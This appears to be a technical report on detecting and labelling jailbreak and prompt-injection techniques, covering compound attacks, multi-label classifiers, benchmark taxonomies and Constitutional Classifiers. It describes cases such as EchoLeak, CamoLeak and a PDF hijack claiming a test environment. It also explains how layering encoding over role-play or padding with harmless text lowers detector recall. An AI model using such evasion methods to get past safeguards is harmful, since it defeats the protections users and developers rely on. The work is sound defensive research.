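No attack in the table has more than three classes, and only three attacks have that many. In the Computer Use hijack, a PDF contained an encoded command, instructions for decoding it and a false claim that the agent was in a test environment. The "Comment and Control" entry pools several texts aimed at different agents, so that attack may be simpler than it appears in the table.

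EchoLeak and CamoLeak both relied on ingenious delivery. EchoLeak's email reached the assistant without the user clicking on anything, and CamoLeak sent out stolen data one character at a time through image addresses. A classifier that reads only the injected text would have no evidence of either trick.

These attacks are probably simpler than attacks in general, because researchers who want to prove that a product has a flaw have little reason to add a technique once a plain instruction works. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that the set consists mostly of systems connected to tools.

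### Do combinations work better?

*Guarding the Guardrails*, a study at Sapienza University of Rome, provides the most direct data on human attackers. In two-hour sessions, 48 participants from a master's course tried to make Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, break its rules in nine tasks, such as producing biased text or revealing a hidden word. The researchers collected 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial messages each, and labelled the techniques by hand. Most dialogues received several labels, but this doesn't show that combining techniques helps.

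The attacks succeeded in 185 dialogues, or 13.6%. The table shows some of the most effective techniques, alone and combined.

| Attack | Successes | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 7 | 110 | 6% |
| Gradual escalation alone | 12 | 36 | 33% |
| Trigger phrases alone | 12 | 41 | 29% |
| Prefix injection, in combinations | 19 | 61 | 31% |
| Prefix injection with a competing goal | 6 | 20 | 30% |
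| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 7 | 22 | 32% |

(Prefix injection usually means dictating how the reply must begin. "Do Anything Now" is a well-known family of jailbreaks that mixes a fictional persona with instructions to drop the rules.)

According to the study, the most effective pair was prefix injection with a competing goal, meaning a legitimate aim paired with a harmful one. But this pair succeeded no more often than gradual escalation alone, or than combinations with prefix injection in general. It succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues (30%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. The true rate is probably below 30%, because the researchers singled out this pair after comparing many.

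Across the study as a whole, using more families of techniques was not associated with more success. Among dialogues that used any technique, the successful ones had labels from an average of 1.8 families and the unsuccessful ones 1.9. Combining techniques could still help, since participants may have added techniques when a task was hard. The tasks differed widely in difficulty, and on one of them 48% of attempts succeeded. The results also come from a single model with 7 billion parameters and may not carry over to larger ones.

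A more controlled experiment also found little benefit from combining techniques. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests with one technique and then rewrite the result with another. They tested all 132 ordered pairs of twelve techniques on older models, namely GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model. They counted a pair as successful if both techniques were still present in the final prompt and the combination beat each technique used alone.

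Only 5% to 14% of the pairs raised the success rate, depending on the model, and no pair raised it on all three models. The strongest single technique, a fictional story, succeeded 47% to 70% of the time, and it generally did worse after another technique than alone. The 5% to 14% may be too high, because Bugnot and colleagues counted any improvement, however small, and measured combinations only on the prompts where both techniques had survived, but single techniques on all 520 prompts.

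Their procedure paired techniques blindly, whereas a person would choose which ones to combine. Timm and colleagues show how much that choice matters. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 parts, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more from the same parts. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas.

| Model | Random attacks that were universal | Expert's attacks that were universal |
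|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

The expert reused a few parts that had worked well before. Several parts the expert left out had almost no effect in the random attacks or made them less successful. Timm and colleagues also never applied more than one transformation to an attack, because models often can't parse text after several transformations. The number of techniques in an attack is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

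### What a second technique does to a detector

A second technique can make an attack easier to detect. Suppose that a detector recognises one technique with probability r₁ and another with probability r₂, and flags the prompt if it recognises either. If the two are side by side and the detector's mistakes on them are independent, then

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

If both probabilities are 60%, recall is 84%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a prompt that hides one technique well may hide the other too.

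Layering techniques can also make an attack harder to detect. Suppose a detector recognises role-play 60% of the time in plain text but can't recognise it in encoded text, and recognises encoded text itself only 20% of the time. Encoding a role-play attack then lowers the detector's recall from 60% to 20%, which eliminates two-thirds of the detections. The encoding makes the attack less effective only if the target model also has trouble decoding it.

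Length can also hide a technique. The simplest probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. If an attack's 20 tokens score 2 each, the average is 2. If the attacker adds an 80-token story whose tokens score 0 each, the average falls to 0.4, even though the prompt still contains the whole attack.

The hardest combinations are those whose parts are all harmless alone. People write role-plays and encode text for ordinary reasons, and developers who want fewer false alarms add such examples to the training data. Let x₁ be 1 if a prompt contains a role-play and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ do the same for encoding. A simple classifier that can treat the combination as special computes

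z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

where a higher z means a more likely attack. Harmless examples of each technique push w₁ and w₂ towards zero. The weight w₁₂ could still mark the two together as suspicious, but if no training prompt contains both, x₁x₂ is always 0. Then w₁₂ has no effect on the loss, and the training data can't determine its value. A large encoder doesn't have a separate weight for each pair and may generalise from related examples. But it still has no direct evidence about how to score that combination.

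### Combinations missing from the training data

Most combinations of techniques are bound to be missing from the curated templates. The 34 techniques in PIAtlas make 561 pairs and 5,984 sets of three, but the templates contain only 631 different sets of any size. Even if all 631 had exactly three techniques, at least 89% of the possible sets of three would never occur as a template's full set. Some of the 631 are probably labelling errors, since the model's technique sets matched the first author's on only 56% of the attacks they both labelled.

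Damianakis and Psounis are more optimistic about combinations of classes, which they consider few enough for a tester to work through. Six classes allow 63 combinations, and 41 of them occur in the curated templates. Many of the missing combinations of techniques may also be pointless or impossible. But a training set that covers a pair of classes may not cover the pair of techniques an attacker chooses. Obfuscation combined with scenario framing could mean a role-play in Base64 or a story in a rare language, and a detector may catch one and miss the other.

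No published experiment seems to have trained a detector on single techniques and then tested it on combinations of them. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* left out whole types of jailbreak, which tests new techniques instead of new combinations. *The Art of the Jailbreak* ran Prompt Guard 2 on generated jailbreaks but did not compare results for single and combined techniques. The two models that resisted all of Timm and colleagues' universal attacks show that a defence can cope with many combinations. But that test covered each company's whole system, including the model's own safety training, so it doesn't show what an input classifier would have caught.

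The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A developer could write the same requests with technique A, with technique B and with both, and write harmless prompts in the same three forms. The developer would then train one classifier on only the single-technique prompts and another on an equal number of prompts that included some combinations. If the first caught far fewer of the combined attacks at the same false positive rate, the lack of combinations in its training data would explain the gap. The harmless prompts matter because a classifier could otherwise do well by flagging anything that contains two techniques.

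The developer would also have to check that each finished prompt still contained both techniques. In Bugnot and colleagues' data for the DeepSeek model, half of the pairs kept both techniques in at most 134 of the 520 prompts (26%). When obfuscation came first, most pairs never kept both. A developer who labelled such prompts by the techniques used to write them, without reading the results, would mislabel most of them because at least one technique would be missing.

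Bugnot and colleagues used a separate language-model classifier for each technique to check whether it had survived. The researchers hand-labelled 266 prompts, each combining two techniques, and the classifiers averaged 91.67% accuracy on them. At that accuracy, both checks would be right on about 84% of prompts if their errors were independent. The hand labels covered only the techniques applied to each prompt, so the test doesn't show how often the classifiers would detect a technique that hadn't been used.

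## Why one label per prompt fails, and what several labels cost

A compound attack has several correct technique labels, but a single-label classifier can return only one of them. More training can't remove that limit because it comes from the labelling scheme. Developers can let the classifier return several labels instead, but this takes more labelling work and makes the results harder to test.

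### How softmax makes techniques compete

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each label. A single-label classifier usually turns these scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the labels, so the probabilities always add up to one, and evidence for one label lowers the probability of every other. A multi-label classifier usually applies a different function, the sigmoid, to each score separately:

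pₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

Suppose a classifier with three labels reads the same role-play in plain text and then in encoded form. The scores below are invented.

| Label | Plain: score | Plain: softmax | Plain: sigmoid | Encoded: score | Encoded: softmax | Encoded: sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3 | 99.5% | 95% | 3 | 49.9% | 95% |
| Encoding | −3 | 0.2% | 5% | 3 | 49.9% | 95% |
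| False authority | −3 | 0.2% | 5% | −3 | 0.1% | 5% |

The evidence for role-play is equally strong in both prompts, but its softmax probability falls by half. The even split is also ambiguous, because a softmax classifier produces it both when there is strong evidence of both techniques and when the evidence suggests only one but doesn't show which.

Training makes this worse. With a single correct label, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is

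∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the label that the annotator chose and 0 for the others. If the annotator labelled the encoded prompt "role-play", the slope is −0.501 for role-play and +0.499 for encoding. The training software moves each score in the opposite direction to its slope, so it raises the role-play score and lowers the encoding score, even though the prompt really is encoded.

Suppose two annotators each label half of 100 prompts that combine role-play with encoding. One always chooses "role-play" and the other always chooses "encoding". If the classifier can't tell who labelled which prompt, its lowest possible average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches by giving each label a probability of 50%. Whichever label it returns will count as wrong on half the prompts, although neither annotator misread anything. If the first annotator had labelled 70 of the prompts,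 the classifier would answer "role-play" every time because of how the annotators divided the work.

Replacing softmax with sigmoids fixes this only if the developer also corrects the labels. If the developer keeps the old labels and treats the technique the annotator didn't choose as absent, both sigmoids also settle at 50%.

### How much one label can recover

Suppose that the average attack has m true labels, and that a classifier assigns one label to each attack and is always right. Its precision is then 1, and

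recall = 1/m

micro-F1 = 2 / (1 + m)

Damianakis and Psounis's curated templates belong to 1.91 classes on average, the sum of the six classes' shares. Any classifier that assigns one label per template can therefore recover at most 52% of the true labels, and its micro-F1 can't exceed 0.69. The table gives both limits for their other data.

| Data | Labels per attack | Highest possible recall | Highest possible micro-F1 |
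|---|---|---|---|
| Curated templates, classes | 1.91 | 52% | 0.69 |
| The same without Agent Security Bench | 2.30 | 43% | 0.61 |
| LLMail-Inject sample, classes | 3.26 | 31% | 0.47 |
| Sample of 64 attacks, techniques | 3.5 | 29% | 0.44 |

Labelling errors hardly affect these limits. Using the first author's labels to correct the class shares raises the limits for the curated templates only to 54% and 0.70.

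A program that always answered "instruction manipulation" would name a correct class for 99.2% of the curated templates. Its micro-F1 would be 0.68, almost the highest score possible with one label, even though its answers would carry no information about the input.

This nearly universal class also lowers the single-label limit. If a developer dropped it and added a "none of these" answer for plain commands, a perfect single-label classifier would recover about two-thirds of the remaining labels in the curated templates, but still only about 42% in LLMail-Inject.

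### The case for one category per prompt

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, deliberately gives each jailbreak prompt exactly one category. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain why in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*.

The consortium's previous jailbreak benchmark measured how much a model's safety score fell when testers rewrote ordinary test prompts as jailbreaks. It grouped the attacks under informal labels, so users could not easily tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted. If a score improved between releases, the model might have become safer, or the mix of attacks might have changed.

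Maple and colleagues want explicit rules that lead independent annotators to the same category for the same prompt. Each category then has a separate set of prompts, and its attack success rate can be compared across models and releases. An auditor can also check why a benchmark contains a given attack and how much of the taxonomy the benchmark covers. If one prompt counted towards several categories, a small set of prompts could appear to cover much of the taxonomy.

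Overlapping categories can also mislead. Suppose a test has 100 attacks, of which 50 use only role-play, 40 use only encoding and 10 use both. If a model resists all but the 10 combined attacks, its failure rate is 17% for role-play (10 of 60) and 20% for encoding (10 of 50), although it resists each technique alone. Giving each prompt one category doesn't fix this. If the tester labels all 10 as role-play, the failure rates are 17% for role-play and 0% for encoding. The tester has to report combinations separately or leave them out.

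Assigning each response to one category also makes it easier to check the judges that grade models' responses. MLCommons found that a judge with good overall accuracy can still do badly on particular kinds of attack, and it recommends checking judges on each kind separately.

The taxonomy divides jailbreaks into four branches according to how the prompt manipulates the model.

| Branch | What the attacker does | Examples |
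|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning | Misspellings, synonyms |
| Encoding Abuse | Changes how the text is represented | Base64, invisible characters, JSON wrappers |
| Overt Carriers | Openly tells the model to behave differently | Policy overrides, personas |
| Composition & Ordering | Arranges the parts of the prompt to get past safeguards | Harmless context before a harmful request, fragments for the model to join |

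Composition & Ordering covers attacks that work through the arrangement of instructions within one message, such as alternating safe and unsafe passages. Despite its name, it is not a category for prompts that combine techniques. An encoded role-play would normally go under Encoding Abuse or Overt Carriers, depending on which mechanism is "dominant". If neither clearly dominates, Maple and colleagues leave the prompt out and reserve it for a later version of the taxonomy.

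### Choosing the dominant mechanism

Maple and colleagues assign each prompt to the primary mechanism that gets the unsafe request past the model's safeguards. This rule replaces disagreement about which techniques a prompt uses with disagreement about which technique matters most. The text alone may not show which technique got the request through.

To find the dominant technique in a combined attack, a tester could remove one technique at a time and measure how often the attack still succeeds. Suppose an encoded role-play succeeds 40% of the time, the role-play alone 5% and the encoded request alone 5%. The attack needs both techniques, so neither is dominant. The same prompt may also have different dominant techniques against different systems, because encoding might be essential against a system with a keyword filter and unnecessary against one without.

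A fixed order of priority would make the labels repeatable without any such tests. Meta's first Prompt Guard, for example, classifies an injection that also uses a jailbreaking technique as a jailbreak. But two organisations with different orders of priority could each label the same templates consistently and still report very different mixes of attacks. Scenario framing appears in about 634 of Damianakis and Psounis's curated templates, and 482 of these also use social engineering. If social engineering took priority, at most 152 templates could keep the scenario framing label, and its share would fall from 13.6% to about 3%. If scenario framing took priority, the share of social engineering would fall from 29.5% to 19% or less.

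A single label can raise or lower agreement, depending on what the labellers disagree about. If two people recognise the same two techniques but choose the main one at random, they will agree on the single label only half the time, whereas they would always agree if they listed both. If they agree on the main technique but differ over minor ones, the single label will be more consistent. The labellers of cybersecurity reports mentioned earlier sometimes disagreed about which of two actions was the main one.

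The rule works much better for prompts that testers write for a benchmark than for prompts collected from real use. A tester who takes an ordinary harmful request and applies one documented technique knows the category in advance, although someone still has to check that the rewritten prompt uses the technique. The tester can then compare the model's responses to the original and altered requests, and attribute any difference to that technique.

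Some of the taxonomy's distinctions also depend on how someone made the prompt. Within Perturbation, Maple and colleagues separate handmade edits to a single prompt from edits designed for reuse, which often come from an automated search. A tester who created the prompt knows which kind of edit it contains, but someone who finds a misspelled request in a chat log may not.

A benchmark can also leave out awkward cases. MLCommons excludes multi-turn attacks, indirect injections and combinations with no dominant mechanism. A company labelling real traffic would have to handle all of these. The MLCommons paper's test for whether its taxonomy is complete is also less strict than its one-label rule, because it allows for branches designed to take several labels.

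### A yes-or-no output for each technique

The simplest multi-label classifier has one sigmoid output for each technique and adds up their losses:

loss = −Σₖ [yₖ ln pₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − pₖ)]

For a role-play prompt that is also encoded, the label y is 1 for both techniques, so training raises both scores. The outputs share one encoder, so adding more of them takes almost no extra computing.

The main drawback of using several labels is the extra labelling work. Someone choosing a single label can often stop after finding an obvious technique, but someone choosing several has to decide whether each of the 34 PIAtlas techniques is present. For the 8,663 attacks that Damianakis and Psounis had labelled, that comes to nearly 295,000 decisions.

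Most of these decisions are "no", which makes training harder. Only 5.4% of the curated templates use obfuscation, so an output that never reported it would be right 94.6% of the time. Developers can give the rare positive examples more weight in the loss so that the classifier finds more of them, but this also causes more false alarms, and the outputs no longer match the true probabilities.

Independent outputs can also produce impossible sets of labels. In PIAtlas, a claim of authority counts as social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose and as structural spoofing if it imitates trusted formatting. Suppose copying an attack into a dataset damaged its formatting, so that the claim clearly belongs to exactly one of these classes but a classifier can't determine which. Both outputs will be 0.5. The classifier then assigns both labels at a threshold of 0.4 and neither at 0.6, because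 independent outputs can't encode that exactly one label is correct.

### Chains and combinations

A classifier chain avoids that problem by predicting the labels one at a time and using each answer in the next prediction:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is the prompt and each y is a yes-or-no label. If the chain has already labeled the claim of authority as structural spoofing, it can give social engineering a low probability.

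A chain learns how often labels occur together, but these patterns may reflect the habits of whoever wrote the dataset. Among the curated templates, 76% of those with scenario framing also have social engineering, compared with 22% of the rest. A chain could therefore treat scenario framing as strong evidence of social engineering, although the link may come mostly from how the BrowseSafe attacks were written.

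Early mistakes also affect later labels. If a chain wrongly assigns the scenario framing label, it becomes more likely to assign the social engineering label too. During training, the chain usually receives the correct earlier labels, but in use it has only its own predictions, so it may never have learned to recover from an error. The results can also depend on the order of the labels, and there is often no obvious order.

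PIAtlas's labellers check for obfuscation first, and their later tests depend on the decoded text. So a classifier chain that passed on only the label "obfuscation" would be unable to recognise a role-play inside an encoded passage.

Another option is to treat every combination as its own category. An encoded role-play would belong to a different category from encoding or role-play alone, and the developer could use softmax again. The classifier would learn directly which labels occur together, and it could never return a combination absent from the training data.

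This is manageable for PIAtlas's six classes. Damianakis and Psounis found 41 combinations of classes in the 4,663 curated templates, or about 114 templates per combination. Including techniques raises the number of combinations to 631 and lowers the average to about seven templates. Even that average is inflated, because Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the templates from only five wordings. If each wording has one set of labels, the other 626 combinations have about four templates each, which the developer must split between training and testing.

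The 34 techniques have about 17 billion possible combinations, so even a long list would leave most of them out. Most of these will never occur, but an attacker needs only one that is missing from the list. The classifier would inevitably give that attack the wrong set of labels, even if it had seen each technique many times. A single labelling error can also move a training example into a different category, where it may be the only example.

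### Labelling the words that show each technique

Labellers can also mark the words that show each technique, and a classifier then labels tokens instead of the whole prompt. Damianakis and Psounis describe a template from the AgentDojo benchmark in which the attacker puts the message inside a notice tag, poses as the user and adds a step to the user's task. The tag is structural spoofing, the false identity is social engineering and the added step is instruction manipulation. Since each technique has its own words, the classifier doesn't have to choose one label for the whole prompt.

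Word-level labels also show a reviewer why the classifier made its decision. They can reduce the effect of prompt length too, because a long harmless story need not lower the scores of the tokens in the attack.

Some of the training data already exists, because Damianakis and Psounis have released the quotes their labelling model gave for each label. More than 99.5% of these quotes appear word for word in the attacks, so the model rarely invented one, but it may have chosen the wrong words or missed relevant passages.

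Marking words takes more effort than labelling a whole prompt, and it gives labellers more to disagree about. One labeller might mark only the false job title in a claim of authority, while another marks the whole sentence. A test's scoring rules must then specify how much credit to give for partly overlapping answers. For a 200-token prompt, a classifier that labels each token for 34 techniques makes 6,800 yes-or-no decisions instead of 34.

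Some techniques don't occupy a distinct set of words. An attacker may reword an entire message or put pieces of a request at opposite ends of it. In an encoded role-play, the encoding and the role-play occupy the same words, so each token still needs several yes-or-no outputs. A classifier that can't decode the passage won't find the role-play, however carefully someone has marked the training examples.

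### Separate outputs for goal and framing

Some labels seem mutually exclusive only because a taxonomy lists different kinds of attributes together. "Data theft" is an attacker's goal, while "role-play" is a way of pursuing it. A classifier can predict the goal and the method with separate outputs, each with its own softmax.

SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a security conference talk from October 2026, describes one such classifier, a single model that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and what framing disguises that goal. Starting without any collected attacks, the speaker's team generated harmful prompts from a taxonomy of goals and framings and used an automated judge to check the labels.

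With 10 goals and 12 framings, a single output would need 120 categories to cover every pair, whereas separate outputs for goal and framing need 22. Every role-play example helps train the framing output, whatever its goal. The taxonomy of Iyer and colleagues could be divided the same way. Its 24 cells combine four targets with six kinds of technique, so two outputs could cover them with ten categories.

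Separate labels for framing and harm could also reduce false alarms. A request for a harmless short story and a jailbreak can both be labelled "fiction", while only the jailbreak is labelled "harmful". The developer can therefore teach the classifier to recognise fiction without teaching it that fiction is an attack, but only if the training data includes harmless prompts with the same framings as the attacks.

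Separate outputs don't help when an attack needs two labels from the same output. The SecWest speaker's team tests its classifier with automated agents that wrap attacks in several framings at once. A framing output that could name only one framing would miss the others, so it would need a separate yes-or-no answer for each.

Separate outputs also don't guarantee better detection. The developer has to decide how much to weight each output's loss, and too much weight on naming framings could make the model worse at recognising harm. The SecWest abstract gives no accuracy figures, but it says the team releases a retrained model only if recall holds up and false positives stay within a set limit, which is a sensible safeguard.

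### Missing labels

Developers who want to train a multi-label classifier often have only single-label data, and treating every missing label as a "no" can introduce a huge number of errors.

If someone kept one correct class for each curated template in PIAtlas and recorded the other five as absent, about 4,260 of the 23,315 "no" labels (18%) would be wrong. In the LLMail-Inject sample, where attacks combine more classes, 45% would be wrong.

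The developer can instead leave unknown labels out of the loss. But if the remaining labels are all "yes", the classifier can reduce its loss almost to zero by answering "yes" to everything. It also needs examples in which someone has confirmed that a technique is absent. A practical compromise would be to label a smaller set of prompts completely and use the old single labels only as additional positive examples.

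Even an attempt to label every technique misses some, and the number found can depend on the procedure. In a trial sample, Damianakis and Psounis's labelling model found an average of 3.5 techniques per attack when given one attack at a time, and 3.3 when given four or eight at once. They chose the slower one-at-a-time method for the full dataset. If two developers used different batch sizes and merged their labels, a classifier could learn the resulting difference as if it were a difference between attacks.

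Adding a technique to the taxonomy also creates missing labels, because nobody has looked for it in the older data. A single-label scheme has the same problem, since the new technique might be the dominant one in some old prompts and someone would have to reread them to find out.

### Setting thresholds and measuring results

A single-label classifier can return whichever label has the highest probability, but a multi-label classifier needs a threshold for each label. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest wrong yes-or-no decisions if the probabilities are accurate, but it usually doesn't give the best F1 score.

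To find a better threshold, write the F1 score as

F1 = 2C / (A + T)

where C is the number of correct labels assigned, A is the number of labels assigned and T is the number of true labels. Assigning one more label, with a probability p of being right, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score only if 2p is greater than F1, so the best threshold is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach on that label. A technique that the classifier recognises well, with a best F1 of 0.9, needs a threshold of about 0.45. A difficult technique with a best F1 of 0.4 needs about 0.2.

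Rare techniques usually have too few examples to set a threshold reliably. The curated templates contain 252 obfuscated attacks across eight techniques. If a developer sets aside a fifth of them for choosing thresholds, each technique gets roughly six examples. A classifier that caught five of the six would have an estimated recall of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%.

False alarms also accumulate across labels. If each of 34 outputs has an independent 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 29% of harmless prompts will receive at least one technique label. Developers should therefore not treat any technique label as proof of an attack. It is safer to detect attacks with a separate output and use the technique labels only for prompts that it flags.

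A multi-label classifier can look much better on one measure than on another. The table gives the scores for the program that always answers "instruction manipulation", calculated from Damianakis and Psounis's class frequencies.

| Measure | Curated templates | LLMail-Inject sample |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks for which it names a correct class | 99% | 99% |
| Yes-or-no class decisions that are correct | 84% | 62% |
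| Micro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Attacks with exactly the right set of classes | At most 38% | At most 4% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The useless program gets a low macro-F1 because it scores zero on five of the six classes. But macro-F1 is less stable, since a few mistakes on a rare class can change the average noticeably. Requiring exactly the right set of labels is very strict, because an answer with three of four techniques scores the same as one with none.

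A company that wants to know whether its classifier can recognise encoded attacks needs the recall and precision for encoding. It also needs separate results for encoding alone and encoding combined with other techniques, since an average could hide a failure on the combined attacks. Each extra breakdown leaves fewer test examples in each group, so the company has to collect more labelled attacks to get reliable results.

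## Where trained classifiers work, and what LLM judges change

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest counterexample to the claim that supervised classifiers struggle with adversarial prompts. They block most jailbreak attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the latest version refuses only about one query in 2,000. They check whether a conversation contains forbidden content but don't identify the attacker's technique.

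### Training on written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin with a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The team turns the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
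2. The team varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination.
3. A model that has descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.
4. The team fine-tunes language models on all of this, plus a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

One of the resulting classifiers reads the user's input. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and predicts, at each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the reply stops there.

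Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype on red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. After more than 3,000 hours, by the team's estimate, nobody had found a method that answered all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, far too much for practical use.

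On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier, which read only prompts, therefore accounted for most of the reduction, at least at the prototype's very cautious settings.

The team then built a practical version focused on chemical weapons, with smaller models and many more rules about permitted content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate of jailbreaks, including methods missing from the training data, fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting them to the new version. Anthropic also reports that one participant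 in a bug-bounty programme found a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues compared this version with an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under three sets of instructions, one of which included 32 worked examples. Although the trained classifiers were built on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they blocked more attacks and added fewer refusals than the judge did under any of the three sets. They also cost less to run.

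### A cheaper second generation

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for ways to use it less.

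In the final system, a probe on Claude's own activations checks all traffic. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

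| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teamers' attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run the model it protects.

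The final design refused 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first-generation design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

The evidence on security is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because it rests on a single vulnerability. The 95% confidence interval for the final system is about 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which includes the older design's rate of 0.019. If the two were equally vulnerable, the final system would still do this well about 15% of the time. No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the third design in the table either, but experts working outside the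 programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Which difficulties the design avoids

Judging content removes the need for technique labels. A plain request for a nerve agent and the same request inside an encoded role-play get the same label, so nobody has to choose a dominant technique. Checking the reply also helps with layered attacks, since a classifier that can't decode the prompt may still recognise harmful content in the answer.

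The training data is also better suited to the task, because harmful and harmless examples are altered in the same ways. This makes it harder for the classifier to treat encoding or role-play as proof of an attack. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data and more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers more robust. Akhi saw no such gain from quadrupling a training set, but the added prompts came from the same templates as the rest.

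False alarms are still a problem for questions close to the forbidden subject. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A student and a would-be poisoner can also ask the same question in the same words. The rules base the label on content, so the classifier doesn't have to identify who is asking, but either both people get an answer or both are refused.

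Changing the rules still means generating new data and retraining. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that developers who rely on synthetic tests can overfit to them, and recommend regular attacks by people.

None of this applies to prompt injection. An email telling an assistant to forward the company's sales figures contains no forbidden content, so a classifier trained on rules about weapons would have no basis for blocking it.

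### Written definitions in place of examples

An LLM judge skips the training step and receives the definition with each prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a very simple judge. Google's researchers gave a general model the full prompt, including any retrieved email, and asked whether it contained a prompt injection. They flagged the prompt if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no".

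A developer can change the definition an LLM judge uses by editing its prompt, without retraining. The judge can also return every label that applies, as Claude did when it labelled attacks for Damianakis and Psounis. To add a technique to PIAtlas, they could write a definition and run the 8,663 attacks through the model again.

That convenience doesn't guarantee good decisions. The Google researchers concluded that a low false positive rate requires fine-tuning specifically to detect injections, which again needs labelled examples.

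*Guarding the Guardrails* tested how much a written taxonomy helps a judge. The Sapienza researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 successful jailbreak dialogues from their red-teaming sessions and asked it to name the jailbreaking technique in each dialogue or answer "benign". They ran the test once without their taxonomy in the instructions and once with it.

| Result | Dialogues |
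|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without it | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

Detection rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. This is unlikely to be chance, because a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time if the taxonomy made no difference. But the test had no harmless dialogues, so it can't rule out that a long list of attack techniques simply makes a judge more likely to flag any dialogue.

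Results were much worse in a second test, where GPT-5 read each dialogue up to the model's final reply and listed the techniques likely to make the model comply. The researchers measured average recall at each level of their taxonomy, from the seven broad families to the finest categories.

| Level | Recall without taxonomy | Recall with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Techniques | 0.14 | 0.20 |
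| Variants | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 missed about three-quarters of the families. The researchers didn't report precision, so we can't tell how many of its answers were wrong. The task may also have lowered recall, because GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to work on the next turn, while the human labels were meant to record the combinations of techniques in a dialogue.

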